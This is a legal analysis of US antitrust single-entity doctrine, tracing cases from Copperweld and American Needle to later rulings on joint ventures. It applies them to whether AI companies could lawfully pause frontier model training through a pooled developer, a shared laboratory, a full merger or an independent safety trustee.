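To explain why sharing profits could not be enough for immunity, Justice Stevens drew on an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, who as an appeals judge in 2008 had written separately in a case about baseball trademarks. She warned that if it were enough, any cartel could escape the law by making a joint venture the exclusive seller of its members' competing products. Four cement makers, for example, could set up a company to sell all their cement and divide the proceeds. They would not need to sign an agreement on prices, because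 their representatives on the company's board would set one price for everybody.

Stevens added that a joint company with a single management is generally a better way to run a cartel because members are less likely to defect. He had made much the same point about single firms in his *Copperweld* dissent. Advocates of a pause therefore cannot expect a court to treat a pooled developer's protection against defection as evidence that its owners are a single actor.

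### Two defences that failed

The Seventh Circuit had reasoned that there would be no NFL football unless the teams cooperated. Stevens agreed that they had to cooperate, but held that the reason for cooperating does not affect whether the action is concerted. A nut is useless without a bolt, but an agreement between a nut maker and a bolt maker is still subject to Section 1. The same reasoning would apply if AI companies argued that none of them could realistically pause alone.

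Stevens also doubted that the teams needed to cooperate on licensing. A game needs two teams, but they can play it without all 32 teams selling their logos through one company. The lower court had avoided this problem by defining the product as "NFL football", a single brand that competes with other entertainment and that joint licensing helps promote. Stevens objected that the members of any cartel could call whatever they sold together the "cartel product" and say it could not exist without their cooperation.

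Necessity matters at a later stage, when it leads courts to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, as in the college football case. The NFL could therefore still cite necessity to defend particular agreements, but not to exempt them from antitrust review.

The league's other defence was that NFL Properties had licensed the teams' trademarks for nearly fifty years, during which hat makers, including American Needle, had never dealt with the teams separately. Stevens answered that a history of acting together does not protect the teams' conduct from scrutiny, and that the lack of competition between them may itself result from their agreement.

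This reply is more convincing because the teams were able to license separately. They had made their own deals before 1963, and every team now in the league owned the trademarks it would need to do so.

### The government's test

The United States proposed a position between those of American Needle and the NFL. *In American Needle v. NFL, Supreme Court Holds That NFL Joint*, a commentary by the law firm Pillsbury, describes the test that Solicitor General Elena Kagan put to the Court. Under this test, members of a venture could not conspire if two conditions were met. First, they had to have "effectively merged" the relevant part of their operations, so that they were no longer actual or potential competitors there. Second, the challenged restraint had to have no significant effect on competition outside the merged part.

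The government thought the decisions to sell the teams' logos only as a package, and to have only one headwear licensee, might pass this test. The NFL still opposed the test because it feared that courts would re-examine each of a lawful venture's decisions to see which operations had really merged, and that this would discourage ventures from competing hard.

The Court neither adopted nor rejected the test. In a footnote, Stevens wrote that both decisions would count as concerted action even by the government's own standard, because the teams still owned their trademarks and could license them separately at any time. He also thought it significant that the teams controlled NFL Properties, so its choices were functionally theirs.

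The two reasons could lead to different results in another case. Suppose the teams had permanently sold their trademarks to NFL Properties and given up any right to license them. The company might then have been a single actor when it licensed hats if separate ownership of the trademarks was decisive, but not if control was, because 32 competing businesses would still have been choosing its policy. The opinion supports both readings and does not rank them. Pillsbury concluded that some actions of a joint venture may still be unilateral, but that the extent of the protection is unclear and may be narrow.

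### What happened to the hat licence

The Supreme Court held only that Section 1 applied to Reebok's exclusive licence and that the lower courts must judge the licence under the rule of reason. It did not hold that the licence was illegal. Stevens wrote that teams that need to cooperate "are not trapped by antitrust law". They have a sensible justification for many joint decisions, such as how to schedule games, and a legitimate interest in keeping the teams evenly matched. He added that courts can sometimes apply the rule of reason "in the twinkling of an eye", without a detailed analysis.

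The per se rule was no longer at issue, because Judge Moran had dismissed that part of the complaint in 2005. After the case returned to Chicago, both sides asked for judgment without a trial. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois denied all of these requests in *American Needle, Inc. v. New Orleans Louisiana Saints, et al* (2014).

American Needle wanted the judge to find a violation after an abbreviated review, which courts use when the harm to competition is obvious. She declined because the defendants had plausible evidence of benefits. They said an exclusive licensee had more reason to invest in the brand. They also said the deal had improved the hats' design, quality and distribution, and had coordinated their styles with other clothing.

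The defendants argued that American Needle had not identified a proper market, since NFL hats compete with baseball hats, plain hats, sweatshirts and even shot glasses. Coleman thought a jury could find otherwise, partly because manufacturers had paid substantial premiums to use NFL logos. She also held that American Needle might not need to define a market at all, because it had direct evidence of harm. Soon after the Reebok deal, wholesale prices of licensed hats rose significantly and output fell, and neither returned to its earlier level for years. The defendants disputed these comparisons, arguing, for example, that they did not properly account for changes in the quality of the hats. Coleman left that dispute to the jury.

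At this stage, the defendants tried to present the licence as a deal between a supplier and a manufacturer, which they said would have required American Needle to define a market. Coleman answered that it was also an agreement among the teams, as the Supreme Court had held, and that acting through NFL Properties did not change this.

By early 2015 American Needle, the NFL and Reebok had deposed ten fact witnesses and six experts and expected a three-week trial that October, according to their *Status Report for Reassigned Case* (2015). The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the exclusive licence was lawful. The Northern District of Illinois docket, *Amer Needle Inc v. New Orleans, et al* (2015), records an agreement in principle on 16 February 2015 and a final dismissal on 12 March, more than ten years after American Needle sued. *NFL Ready To Settle Long-Standing Licensing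 Lawsuit Filed By American Needle* (Sports Business Daily, 2015) cites sources who said the NFL would pay an undisclosed sum and keep its licensing system intact.

Consumers had meanwhile brought their own suit over the Reebok deal, alleging that it had raised the price of a fitted cap from $19.99 to $30. The league and Reebok settled that case too, according to *NFL, Reebok to Pay $4.75M to Settle Apparel Antitrust Suit* (2016).

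## Jointly owned ventures between the two cases

Copperweld's subsidiary had one owner, and NFL Properties had 32 that competed with one another. Most pooled AI developers would fall between the two, with a few large companies owning the developer together, handing over part of their business and keeping the rest. The Supreme Court has left such ventures mostly to the federal appeals courts, each of which binds the trial courts in its own region. Several of the leading rulings predate *American Needle*, and some of those rest partly on arguments the Supreme Court rejected in that case.

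### Members that had never competed

In 1982 the city of Mount Pleasant, Iowa, sued a rural electric cooperative, alleging among other things that its member companies had conspired to squeeze the city on the price of wholesale power. Judge Arnold (1988), in *City of Mt. Pleasant, Iowa v. Associated Electric Cooperative, Inc*, describes three tiers of separate corporations. About 425,000 customers owned 43 local distributors. The distributors owned six regional transmission companies, which owned Associated Electric, the generator of nearly all the power. Although the companies below owned it, Associated controlled production and distribution for the whole group, and long-term contracts required each company to buy all its power from the level above.

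The companies each set their own rates and managed their own profits and losses, and they quarrelled. When Associated raised the price of power for resale to cities, two regional companies refused to pay the increase and put the money in escrow. The Eighth Circuit still held that the group was a single enterprise and could not conspire with itself. Arnold compared the quarrels to disagreements on one company's board. He reasoned that the companies were not independent sources of economic power because their power had always depended on cooperation.

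Arnold had to distinguish a Supreme Court precedent, *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972). There the Court condemned 25 supermarket chains for dividing up territories, and the purchasing cooperative they owned had almost the same legal structure as the one in his case. He reasoned that the supermarkets were actual or potential competitors, while the city had no real evidence that any of the power companies were. The city could point only to two disputes over which company should negotiate with a municipal customer, and neither involved competition on price.

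The result in *Mt. Pleasant* would probably be the same under *American Needle*, because the members' lack of competition with each other would matter just as much under the later test. Both courts also relied on *Sunkist*, which involved citrus growers with three cooperatives. Arnold's point about mutual dependence is weaker today, since Stevens held in *American Needle* that needing to cooperate does not turn concerted action into unilateral conduct.

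### One league, several markets

The Chicago Bulls wanted to show more of their games on WGN, a television station that cable systems carried nationwide. The National Basketball Association (NBA) wanted to limit these broadcasts to 15 or 20 a season and charge a fee for each. Its 29 teams had separate owners, who voted on league policy and competed for players. The trial judge ruled that the teams could not be a single entity without a complete unity of interest.

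Judge Frank Easterbrook rejected that test in the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Professional Sports Limited Partnership v. National Basketball Association* (1996). He reasoned that General Motors is not a cartel merely because one division wants a high price for the parts it supplies to another.

Easterbrook thought a league might be one firm when it sells broadcast rights and several firms when it hires players, an approach that Kanne later applied to the NFL. Easterbrook also noted that the teams, unlike General Motors' factories, could secede and form a new league. He did not settle the NBA's status but sent the case back for a full rule-of-reason analysis, in which the Bulls and WGN would first have to prove that the league had market power.

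Judge Richard Cudahy agreed with the outcome but asked more directly whether a team could gain at the league's expense. He imagined a firm whose salespeople vote on one another's bonuses. Each salesperson benefits if the firm does well but can also benefit by shifting money away from colleagues, so the vote may not produce the most efficient bonuses. Team owners who do not share all the revenue from all games are in a similar position.

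The Seventh Circuit cited the NBA and *Mt. Pleasant* rulings as extensions of *Copperweld* when it ruled for the NFL in *American Needle* (2008), which the Supreme Court reversed. Easterbrook's practice of examining one activity at a time is still sound, and Stevens confined his own analysis to trademark licensing. But Easterbrook also argued that a league could be treated as one firm because its teams must cooperate, and that reason is no longer valid. Cudahy's question is closer to current law, because the teams' separate profits were one of Stevens's grounds for treating NFL Properties' decisions as concerted action.

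### Owners who also run the business

Major League Soccer (MLS) is a closer model for a jointly owned AI developer, because the company held the main assets. *Fraser v. Major League Soccer, L.L.C* (Boudin, 2002) describes a company that owned all 12 teams, their trademarks and broadcast rights, and the players' contracts. Investors ran nine of the teams under agreements with the company. They hired coaches and local staff at their own expense, and together they held a majority on the league's governing board. They had agreed not to bid against one another for players, and eight players sued over that restriction.

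Each operator received a fee that included half of its team's local ticket receipts, and all the investors shared the league's remaining revenue equally. An operator could also sell its rights to run a team and keep much of the value it had built.

The trial court held that MLS and its operators were a single entity. Boudin, writing for the First Circuit, was unconvinced. He accepted that *Copperweld* would protect a company through which ordinary investors owned and managed every team. But the MLS operators had businesses of their own within the league, and they controlled the company. They could use it to limit competition among themselves, much as the mattress makers had used Sealy. Boudin called MLS a "hybrid arrangement", somewhere between a single company and an agreement among competitors.

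The court left MLS's status as a single entity undecided because the players would have lost anyway. Their Section 1 claim relied on the same market, top-division professional soccer in the United States, that the jury had rejected in the trial of their Section 2 claims. The per se rule did not help them either, because the integration was real and the investors had not competed with one another before MLS existed. AI companies that already compete could not argue that they had no prior competition.

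Of the rulings before 2010, *Fraser* has held up best. In *American Needle*, Stevens used Boudin's phrase "diversity of entrepreneurial interests" to explain what a market loses when separate firms combine. *Fraser* also shows that moving assets into a joint company may not be enough to make it a single entity. MLS owned almost all the assets that NFL Properties lacked, but its single-entity status was still doubtful because of who ran it and how they earned their money.

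### The law in San Francisco

Federal trial courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit, whose main ruling on jointly owned companies is *Freeman v. San Diego Association of Realtors* (2003). Local associations of real estate agents owned a company that ran the county's shared database of homes for sale. Each association provided support services to the agents who used the database, for a fee that the associations had fixed through the company. The associations argued that they and the company were a single entity. The court disagreed and held that fixing the fee violated Section 1.

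The test in *Freeman* is whether the firms form an economic unit. Evidence includes substantial common ownership, a duty to act for another firm's benefit, or an agreement to divide profits and losses. The San Diego associations looked after their own earnings, and their profits did not all end up "under the same corporate mattress", a phrase Lindsay found in a later judge's opinion. *American Needle* supports the result but weakens part of the test, because sharing profits can no longer be enough by itself.

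The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result after *American Needle*, in *Robertson v. Sea Pines* (2012). Competing estate agents ran a listing service whose rules required each agent to keep a local office and barred them from charging separately for individual services. The agents argued that only one firm, the listing service, had made the rules. The court answered that the rules were an agreement among the agents.

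The later judge who quoted *Freeman* was a federal trial judge in Washington State, also within the Ninth Circuit. The state's attorney general had sued Franciscan, a hospital group, and The Doctors Clinic, a physicians' practice that had begun charging Franciscan's negotiated rates. Franciscan had bought the clinic's surgery centre and laboratory, leased almost all its other assets and taken final control of its budget. In 2018 the attorney general asked the judge to rule that Franciscan and the clinic were separate actors because they had no common owner. He refused because no precedent made common ownership essential to a single entity. But he did not rule that they were a single entity either, because there was evidence that they still competed for patients, and the clinic might compete with Franciscan again if the agreement ended. Lindsay recounts that the parties settled before a trial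 could resolve the question.

Full ownership is much simpler. *Arandell Corp. v. CenterPoint Energy Services, Inc.* (9th Cir. 2018) concerned a company that sold natural gas in Wisconsin while wholly owned by Reliant Energy. Gas buyers accused Reliant of fixing prices with other companies, and the subsidiary said it had not known about the scheme. Relying on *Copperweld*, the court treated the two as one enterprise and reversed a judgment in the subsidiary's favour. Single-entity status can therefore hurt a defendant as well as help it. A laboratory wholly owned by a pooled developer could coordinate freely with its parent, but might find it harder to deny responsibility for the parent's agreements with outside competitors.

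### Hospitals that pooled their income

Four hospitals in the Dayton, Ohio, area came closer to merging than most joint ventures do. They could not merge because one had a Catholic owner that was not free to join a non-Catholic entity. Instead, they signed a joint operating agreement and acted through a company called Premier, which owned no assets and treated no patients. A small, physician-owned rival hospital alleged that the four had pressed insurers and doctors not to deal with it. It had evidence that a Premier executive told one of the rival's investors that "you are the enemy and that this is war".

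The trial court ruled that the hospitals were a single entity because Premier controlled them by contract. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health System*. Judge Merritt emphasised that each hospital still owned its assets, had its own chief executive and board, and made its own decisions about staff and medical strategy. A consultant hired by Premier had interviewed 44 executives and other key figures, who described a "confederation of autonomous organizations", and had found that the hospitals competed with one another for market share. In *Freeman*, which Merritt quoted, the defendants had likewise "sabotage[d] their theory by their own admissions".

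Judge Richard Griffin, who dissented, relied on the text of the agreement. The hospitals pooled their net incomes each year and split the total by fixed percentages. One owner, MedAmerica, received 55.35%. If a patient brought in a profit of $10,000, MedAmerica received $5,535 whichever hospital in the group treated the patient, so it had little financial reason to lure patients away from the others. Premier also approved budgets and strategic plans, negotiated with insurers, and could dismiss any hospital's chief executive. The hospitals could not sell important assets to outsiders without Premier's consent, and Griffin considered them owners of those assets "in name only".

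The judges also disagreed about motive. Merritt treated the hospitals' hostility to the newcomer as evidence that they were separate actors. Griffin objected that a wish to exclude a third party is no evidence of whether the hospitals compete with one another. He was right, because a single firm can be just as hostile to a new competitor. Merritt had relied on a passage in *American Needle* about whether a restraint is reasonable, a question courts reach only after finding concerted action.

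The Sixth Circuit held only that a jury could find the hospitals to be separate actors, and no jury considered the question. According to Lindsay, Judge Jeffrey Sutton, concurring in a later appeal, wrote that Griffin's dissent "got it right". Two appeals judges therefore thought the hospitals' status needed a trial, and two thought the hospitals were plainly one entity.

Health insurers made a different argument in a case about the Blue Cross and Blue Shield trademarks. They had transferred their individual marks to a national association, which licensed them back for use in separate territories, and they argued that the association, as sole owner, was simply managing its own property. In 2018 a federal judge in Alabama agreed that the marks resembled the NFL's league-wide logo more than the teams' own logos, but would not declare the insurers a single entity. Some of them had once held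 individual rights in the marks, which seems to have mattered even after the transfer, and there was evidence that they would have competed under the Blue brand without the exclusive territories.

### Pricing by a lawful venture

*Texaco v. Dagher* (2006) concerned a joint venture in which Texaco and Shell combined their refining and sale of petrol in the western United States. The venture charged the same price for both brands, which petrol station owners called price-fixing. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a lawful venture that really combines its owners' businesses does not commit a per se violation by choosing what to charge for its own products. The holding concerns the per se rule, though it is easy to mistake for a single-entity ruling.

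The holding does not cover the rule of reason, because the station owners had not brought a claim under it. Sagers points out that the Court also declined to consider the companies' argument that Section 1 does not apply to joint ventures at all. *Dagher* therefore removes one method of condemning a venture's prices but leaves Section 1 in force. Suppose two dairies combine their entire cheese business and the new company raises its prices. Under *Dagher*, customers cannot win merely by showing that two former competitors now charge one price, but they might win by proving harm to competition.

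The opinion's language caused some of the confusion. The Court described the venture's pricing as little more than a decision by "a single entity". It also exempted a venture's "core activity" from the ancillary restraints doctrine, which requires a restriction that accompanies a legitimate venture to be reasonably necessary to it. Sagers thinks the venture was less integrated than the Court assumed. Its owners still competed elsewhere in the world, it was meant to last only five years and ended after four, and its prices rose substantially despite evidence of falling costs.

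The Dayton case shows how far *Dagher* extends when a venture restricts outsiders. The rival hospital relied solely on the per se rule and lost in 2019. According to Justia's *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health System* (2019), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that conduct is illegal per se only if it is so obviously anticompetitive that it has no plausible benefit to competition, and that Premier's exclusive contracts might have lowered the cost of care. The law firm Jones Day (2019) describes the decision as one of the first to apply *Dagher* to a legitimate venture's dealings with suppliers and customers. The contracts avoided the per se rule because the court found them reasonably ancillary to the venture, though not among its core activities.

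Premier accounted for about half of Dayton's hospital admissions, so a claim under the rule of reason might have been stronger. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2019 (*Med. Ctr. at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health Sys*).

### What has decided these cases

Only one of nine rulings on shared ventures, *Mt. Pleasant*, accepted the single-entity defence outright. The other eight are the NBA case, *Fraser*, *Freeman*, *American Needle*, *Robertson*, the 2016 Dayton decision, and the cases about Franciscan and Blue Cross. The sample is incomplete, and the Seventh Circuit mentions another success for the defence, in a case about professional golf. A rough count of the reasons that courts gave still produces a useful ranking:

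1. **Continuing competition.** Whether the members competed, or could have, mattered in eight of the nine cases. The exception is the NBA case, in which Easterbrook considered it mainly in relation to hiring players.
2. **Control.** Who actually made the decisions was important in at least four: *Fraser*, *American Needle*, Dayton and Franciscan. Owners with rival businesses weaken the defence if they direct the venture. A manager who can overrule them strengthens it.
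3. **Pooled profit.** Separate earnings counted against the defendants in about as many cases. Pooling did not have the opposite effect to the same degree, since the Dayton hospitals shared all their net income and still faced a trial.
4. **Retained assets.** These counted against the football teams and the Dayton hospitals. MLS and the Blue Cross association held the important assets themselves, and neither won on that ground.
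5. **Freedom to leave.** The NBA teams' power to secede and the Washington clinic's possible return to competition supported an argument for separateness, but neither decided a case.
6. **Ownership share.** Full ownership by one parent is conclusive, as in *Copperweld* and *Arandell*. Below that level, none of the nine cases turned on the size of a stake.

The last factor ranks low partly because these ventures had many owners, none with a controlling stake. Where one company owns a majority, Lindsay thinks courts are still highly likely to treat parent and subsidiary as one entity, unless the minority shareholders have unusual powers to protect themselves.

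### How far the doctrine should reach

Easterbrook's NBA opinion is the best-known argument for a broad doctrine. He feared that courts would otherwise supervise ordinary business decisions, and he thought cooperation inside an organisation often helps it compete with others. James Keyte, a lawyer who represented sports leagues, saw *Dagher* as a new basis for such arguments. He reported that one reading of the case would have courts treat a venture essentially as a merger if its owners have put all their relevant competitive assets into it.

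Before the Supreme Court decided *American Needle*, Sagers argued that if a trademark licensing arrangement among football teams counted as integration, competitors throughout the economy would claim to have integrated around some shared purpose. In the worst case, he feared, Section 1 would apply only to the crudest price-fixing and division of markets. He also doubted that courts could find a workable line between an integrated venture and an ordinary agreement. The Court's decision averted the outcome he feared most, but the disagreements over Dayton suggest that he was right to doubt courts could draw that line.

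McCann (2010), in *American Needle v. NFL*, also opposed single-entity status for leagues and thought they should ask Congress for narrow exemptions instead. He wrote that before the Reebok deal, the NFL's licensing adviser had blamed weak sales on too many manufacturers and wanted to "create the dynamic of supply and demand". McCann took this to mean that the league should set prices and output as a monopolist would. A broad single-entity doctrine could protect such conduct.

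Herbert Hovenkamp offers a clearer criterion. Merritt quotes the leading antitrust treatise, which Hovenkamp wrote with Phillip Areeda, as saying that joint ventures are most threatening when the participants are actual or potential competitors. The Supreme Court cited an earlier article by Hovenkamp when it described the football teams as separately controlled potential competitors. The legal scholar Nathaniel Grow, whom Merritt also quotes, would deny single-entity status whenever competitors control the venture or the venture controls them. Grow's rule is easier to apply, but its second half seems too strict, because *Copperweld* still protects a parent that controls two subsidiaries competing for the same customers.

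Two judges suggested ways to avoid the problem. Cudahy considered a presumption that only a venture with a single owner can be a single entity, which he called a simple "if not courageous" solution. Boudin leaned towards making the rule of reason more flexible rather than developing new tests for hybrid ventures. He wrote that the best arguments for the MLS restrictions, that the league was new and risky and had not combined existing competitors, had little to do with its corporate structure. His approach makes sense for soccer but would offer less to companies that want to avoid litigation altogether.

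Companies could get more certainty by integrating fully, but sports investors have resisted this. Several leagues tried true single-entity structures, mostly in the mid-1990s, and Sagers reports a general view that they were seeking *Copperweld* immunity. The experiments went badly financially, and the only leagues to survive were those that changed their structure to let investors own teams separately.

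## Four designs for a pooled AI developer, tested

The case for pausing through a pooled developer is that the pool would be one firm managing its own output. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pool alone decides on the pause.
2. Its owners have no separate interests in that decision.
3. The pause removes no independent centre of decision-making from the market.
4. The pause is therefore not concerted action, and Section 1 does not apply.

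The premises follow the elements of the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). Justice Stevens did not rank these elements, so a plaintiff could challenge a pool that fails any of them.

Whether the pause removes a decision-maker depends on the date a court uses for comparison. Compared with the industry before the pool existed, the pause plainly leaves fewer developers deciding for themselves. Compared with the day before the pause, it may remove nobody, because the owners had already stopped training separately. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2009 brief in *American Needle, Inc. v. NFL*, which proposed the effective-merger test, supports using the later date. On the government's view, founding a joint venture is concerted action, but later decisions inside the merged part of the business can be unilateral. The argument for a pooled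 pause therefore holds only to the extent that forming the pool has already ended competition in training.

The brief also quotes an example from Areeda and Hovenkamp's treatise that fits a pause closely. If the NFL schedules only 12 games a year, it limits output, but the decision is essentially unilateral because it affects only the league's own product. If the NFL also forbids team owners to organise extra games outside the league, that rule is concerted action because it restricts the owners' other business. By analogy, a pool that switches off its own training run would be acting essentially unilaterally, while a rule forbidding its owners to train models elsewhere would be concerted action.

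A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986). Moving companies that ran a national van line together had barred members from carrying goods between states on their own account. Judge Robert Bork rejected their claim to be a single enterprise because the members were actual or potential competitors of the venture, but he upheld the ban as reasonable. A pause achieves little if a pool's owners can keep training models elsewhere, so the pool must either make such a ban unnecessary or be ready to defend it.

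### Who holds what

The table shows how each design would normally work, although the contracts could vary the details.

| | Contract pool | Shared laboratory | Full contribution | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, model weights and staff | Each company | The laboratory, except what owners need to adapt and run their products | The pool | The merged firm |
| Customers | Each company | Each owner | The pool | The merged firm |
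| Vote on a pause | A committee of competitors | Owners' representatives | Owners' representatives | One board and management |
| Profits | Each company's own sales | Owners' shares plus their own sales | Owners' shares | One set of shareholders |
| Could an owner resume training alone? | Yes, by breaking its promise | Probably, with its remaining chips and staff | Only by building a new laboratory | No separate owner remains |

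### An owner's vote, in numbers

Here is an illustration with invented figures. Three companies each own a third of a pool, and a proposed pause would cost the pool $9 billion in profit. An owner's gain from the pause is:

*its share of the change in the pool's profit + the change in its own outside profit*

The pause costs each owner $3 billion through its shares. But one owner also sells an assistant built on an older model, and that assistant earns $5 billion more because its rivals get no better model. That owner gains $2 billion overall, so it votes for the pause in its interest as a competitor, although the pool would lose money.

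If the other two owners have no such product, they each lose $3 billion and can outvote the first owner. If one of them is in the same position as the first, the pause passes by two votes to one, even though a manager concerned only with the pool's profits would have refused it.

An owner profits from the pause if its outside businesses gain more than its share of the pool's loss. The threshold is $3 billion for a one-third owner but only $0.9 billion for a one-tenth owner. Adding owners therefore makes it easier for their outside businesses to determine the vote.

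In a full merger, the second term disappears because the older assistant and the postponed model belong to the same firm. Any sales the assistant takes from the firm's other products cancel out, and management considers one total.

The formula leaves out fear of the technology, which may be the owners' real reason for pausing. A court would also ignore it at this stage, because Stevens held that the justification for cooperating is irrelevant to whether the action is concerted. But if a pause would cost every owner money, it is harder to argue that they voted for it to protect their other products.

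The voting rule probably matters less than these incentives. Stevens said that NFL Properties needed more than a bare majority, but Werden (2011), in *The Application of the Sherman Act to Joint Ventures*, points out that the lower courts never found this and that the company's articles did not mention it. Werden, a Justice Department economist giving his own views, adds that shareholders in any public company vote in their own interests.

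### Contract pool

The contract pool fails on every premise. Its members hold all the chips and customers, compete for the same sales, and could each train a larger model now if they had not promised to wait. The committee that announces the pause is even less independent than NFL Properties, which had its own management.

Sharing some resources would not change this. Felstead lists shared computing and an agreement to pause as separate forms of collaboration, and the shared computing he describes is for safety work. Companies that ran safety tests on a common cluster and promised to pause would still be separate developers with an agreement about output. The lack of a precedent on AI hardly matters, because these companies would not be one actor under any plausible reading of *Copperweld* or *American Needle*.

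### Shared laboratory

A laboratory that trains models for its owners supplies them with an input, much as a jointly owned mill supplies flour to competing bakeries. Werden considers such ventures particularly unlikely to act as ordinary profit-seeking firms, because the owners tend to base their decisions on what they earn from their own customers.

He describes two ways the owners could use the venture to raise prices. The simpler one is to make it produce less, so that they all have less to sell. The other is to make it overcharge them. Suppose serving one more customer costs the venture $4, but it charges its three equal owners $10. It pays out the $6 profit in equal dividends, regardless of which owner won the customer. That owner pays $10 and gets back $2, so it sets its own prices as if each customer cost $8 rather than $4. All three owners therefore have the same reason to charge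 more, without ever discussing their prices.

A pause could work like the restriction on output. It would keep a better model from all the owners at once, so none of them would have to fear that another would launch first.

The owners could reply that they stopped competing over the quality of their underlying models when they formed the laboratory. They still compete on price, design and service, which the pause does not restrict. This is a reasonable argument that they have effectively merged their training operations, as the government's test requires. But new models largely determine which products the owners can launch and when, so a pause at the laboratory would also affect their competition for customers, which the test does not allow.

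The owners would also keep much of what they need to train models themselves, because they would still need chips to run their assistants and engineers to adapt the shared model. The pause may not hold unless something stops them from using both for frontier training, but a ban in the founding contracts would be concerted action for the reason Bork gave in *Rothery*.

A court would therefore probably treat a pause by the shared laboratory as concerted action. This is less certain than for the contract pool, partly because judges may read *American Needle* differently. Werden thinks owners must act on their outside interests, not merely have them, for their conduct to be concerted. But Stevens also stressed that the teams had "distinct, potentially competing interests", which suggests that a potential conflict may be enough. On Werden's reading, owners who could prove that the pause cost each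 of them money would have a respectable defence. They would have to prove it from internal forecasts and board papers, which a jury might have to assess years after the pause.

### Full contribution

The closest parallel to full contribution is Equilon, the petrol venture in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006). Texaco and Shell filled its board with their own representatives, but the Court described them as sharing its profits "in their role as investors, not competitors". The Court also quoted an appeals judge who had observed that Equilon owned all the facilities for the business, from research and storage to sales. A pool that held every frontier training cluster, model and customer contract would fit that description well.

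Werden's reading of *American Needle* leads to a similar result. Owners with no competitively significant interests outside a venture can be expected to maximise its profits, as partners do in a firm where nobody practises on the side. His example is Penn-Olin, a chemical company that two manufacturers founded in 1960 with half the shares each. It apparently ran as an ordinary business, and neither parent competed in its market. *Copperweld*'s argument about control would not cover a company with two equal owners, but Werden's argument about their interests could.

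An older case, *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), points the other way. In 1940 the only daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, combined their printing, distribution and sales of advertising and subscriptions but kept separate newsrooms. They split the profits in a fixed ratio and promised not to publish anything that competed with the joint business. The Supreme Court held that the provisions ending their commercial competition were illegal per se. Congress soon overrode the result for newspapers, and Werden thinks courts would now treat such an arrangement as a merger, but he concedes that the Court in *Dagher* never explained why *Citizen Publishing* did not apply.

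Full contribution also depends on the owners' remaining businesses being unrelated to the pool. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from AI models, so if they contributed everything they would be little more than holding companies. Google uses AI models in its search engine and sells cloud computing. If a pause kept a better model away from competing search engines, the benefit to Google could exceed its share of the pool's loss. Google could also afford to build another laboratory, so it would remain a potential competitor unless it promised not to train models. That promise would be concerted action, even if a court upheld it as a reasonable part of the venture.

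A full-contribution venture whose owners had little other business would more likely than not count as a single entity when it paused its own training. If Google were an owner, the chances would be closer to even. Both estimates are rough because no court has applied the doctrine to an AI developer, and the case law on such ventures is unsettled. The Supreme Court left their status open in *Dagher* and again in *American Needle*, and the Sixth Circuit split two to one over the Dayton hospitals.

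### Full merger

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Copperweld* covers this design almost completely. The merged firm could order all its laboratories to stop training, even if they remained wholly owned subsidiaries, and the laboratories' former independence would not turn the order into an agreement.

In *American Needle*, Stevens allowed for a rare exception when the people deciding for a firm act on their own separate interests. Several of the appeals decisions he cited concern hospitals, where doctors with their own practices may help decide whether a competing doctor can work there. A merged developer could have a similar problem if the directors who voted for a pause had large personal stakes in another AI company. It could largely avoid this by requiring them to sell those stakes or abstain.

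The merged firm's decision to pause its own training would almost certainly be unilateral. A precedent on AI would add little, because the ruling in *Copperweld* depended on who owned the companies, not what they made. But if the firm stopped on condition that an independent rival stopped too, the two would have made an agreement, which the single-entity doctrine would not protect.

### A safety trustee

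In a shared laboratory or a full contribution, the owners could let an independent board or safety trustee decide whether to pause. They would still receive the profits but have no vote on the pause. That would weaken the objection that competitors control the joint company, an objection that counted against the football teams.

Meyers, in *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, discusses *Sonitrol of Fresno v. AT&T* (1986), in which a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that AT&T could conspire with its affiliates. AT&T held a 32.6% interest and had control in practice, but the affiliates' boards had the legal power to make their own decisions. By the same reasoning, an independent trustee would make the pool a separate actor from its owners. The trustee could stop the pool's own training unilaterally, but a private understanding with one of the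 owners about when to do so could be an agreement between two actors.

The trustee would have to be independent in practice. If the owners can dismiss the trustee at will, they still control the decision indirectly. A detailed mandate can have the same effect. If the owners agree when they form the pool that the trustee must stop training whenever a model shows dangerous capabilities on a specified test, they have made the decision themselves, and the trustee only reads the result. A trustee with real discretion carries less legal risk under Section 1, although developers that want predictable safety rules may prefer the fixed test.

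Neither *Copperweld* nor *American Needle* involved a decision-maker whose duty was safety. A safety trustee would sometimes deliberately sacrifice profits, contrary to the usual presumption that people inside a firm try to maximise them. But a trustee with no stake in any AI business would have no outside commercial interest to serve. That should considerably strengthen the single-entity defence for a full contribution. In a shared laboratory, it would make a weak defence only arguable, because the owners would still sell competing products.

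A trustee could not stop a contract pool from being an agreement between rivals, because the companies' promise to obey the trustee would itself be the agreement. Sotomayor wrote in her baseball opinion, in a passage Stevens quoted, that competitors cannot avoid liability by acting "through a third-party intermediary".

### Owners with cloud or chip businesses

An owner might contribute its models and researchers but keep its data centres or its chip design business. It would then need only a new team and a model to build on to train again, which makes it harder to claim that the pool has ended competition in training.

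The retained business could also change the owner's vote. Suppose a one-third owner in the earlier illustration rents data centres to the pool and would lose $1 billion in rent during a pause. That owner would be $4 billion worse off in total and would have more reason than the others to object. If it instead rented computing to developers outside the pool, and they won customers during the pause, it might earn an extra $4 billion and come out $1 billion ahead.

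Werden's test counts only competitively significant outside interests. Income from renting out computing is further from the pool's market than income from a competing assistant, but it could still matter if it were large enough to decide a vote. The owners could reduce the problem by giving the pool a long, exclusive lease on the training clusters at a fixed rent. The landlord would then receive the same rent whether or not the pool was training, and could not use those machines to train a model of its own. The lease would not cover the landlord's other data centres.

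### One owner with 80%

A pool in which one company owns 80% and a former competitor owns the rest looks more like a parent with a subsidiary. Meyers surveyed the case law in 2001 and found that courts disagreed about partial ownership. Some required a stake close to 100%, while others asked only whether the parent had legal control.

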